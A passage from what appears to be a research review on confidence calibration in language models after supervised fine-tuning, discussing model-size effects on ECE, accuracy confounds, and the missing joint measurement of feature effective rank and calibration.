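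Model size has shown no consistent effect on confidence or calibration after SFT. After ordinary SFT, Gemma2-2B was more overconfident on MMLU and GlobalMMLU than Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but it differs from them in architecture and pretraining as well as size. Yaldiz and colleagues found no trend in ECE across three sizes of Qwen3, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found no link between the accuracy of base models and their calibration. In *Continual Calibration*, the largest Llama-3 model lost the most coverage relative to its accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that the effect of size on entropy differed between model families.

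Differences in accuracy can also create an apparent trend in ECE. Xie and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.256 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 and 0.159 for the 12-billion-parameter version. The larger model was also 9.7 points more accurate, which matches the difference in ECE. If both models were overconfident in every bin, they had the same average confidence, about 98%.

### The missing joint measurement

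No published study appears to have measured feature diversity and calibration in the same SFT run of a language model. *False Fixed Points* (2025), the closest theoretical work, suggests that some confident errors are stable because the model has compressed the features that separate true from false answers into a region of low effective rank. It proposes testing this by changing the inputs slightly and comparing the effective rank of the resulting feature changes for confident errors and correct answers. This would test whether low rank is linked to errors within one model, but not whether SFT lowers the rank.

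Two separate studies allow a rough comparison of feature diversity and confidence. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during SFT and DPO in the Tülu 3.1 checkpoints they measured. *The Alignment Paradox* tracks confidence through the same stages in a model that also started from Llama-3.1-8B, and reports lower entropy after SFT and wider gaps between logits after preference training. If the two models behaved alike, confidence and feature diversity rose together during SFT and DPO, contrary to the diversity explanation. But the studies used different test inputs and may have used different checkpoints. The error bound also depends on the smallest singular value, which can fall while effective rank rises.
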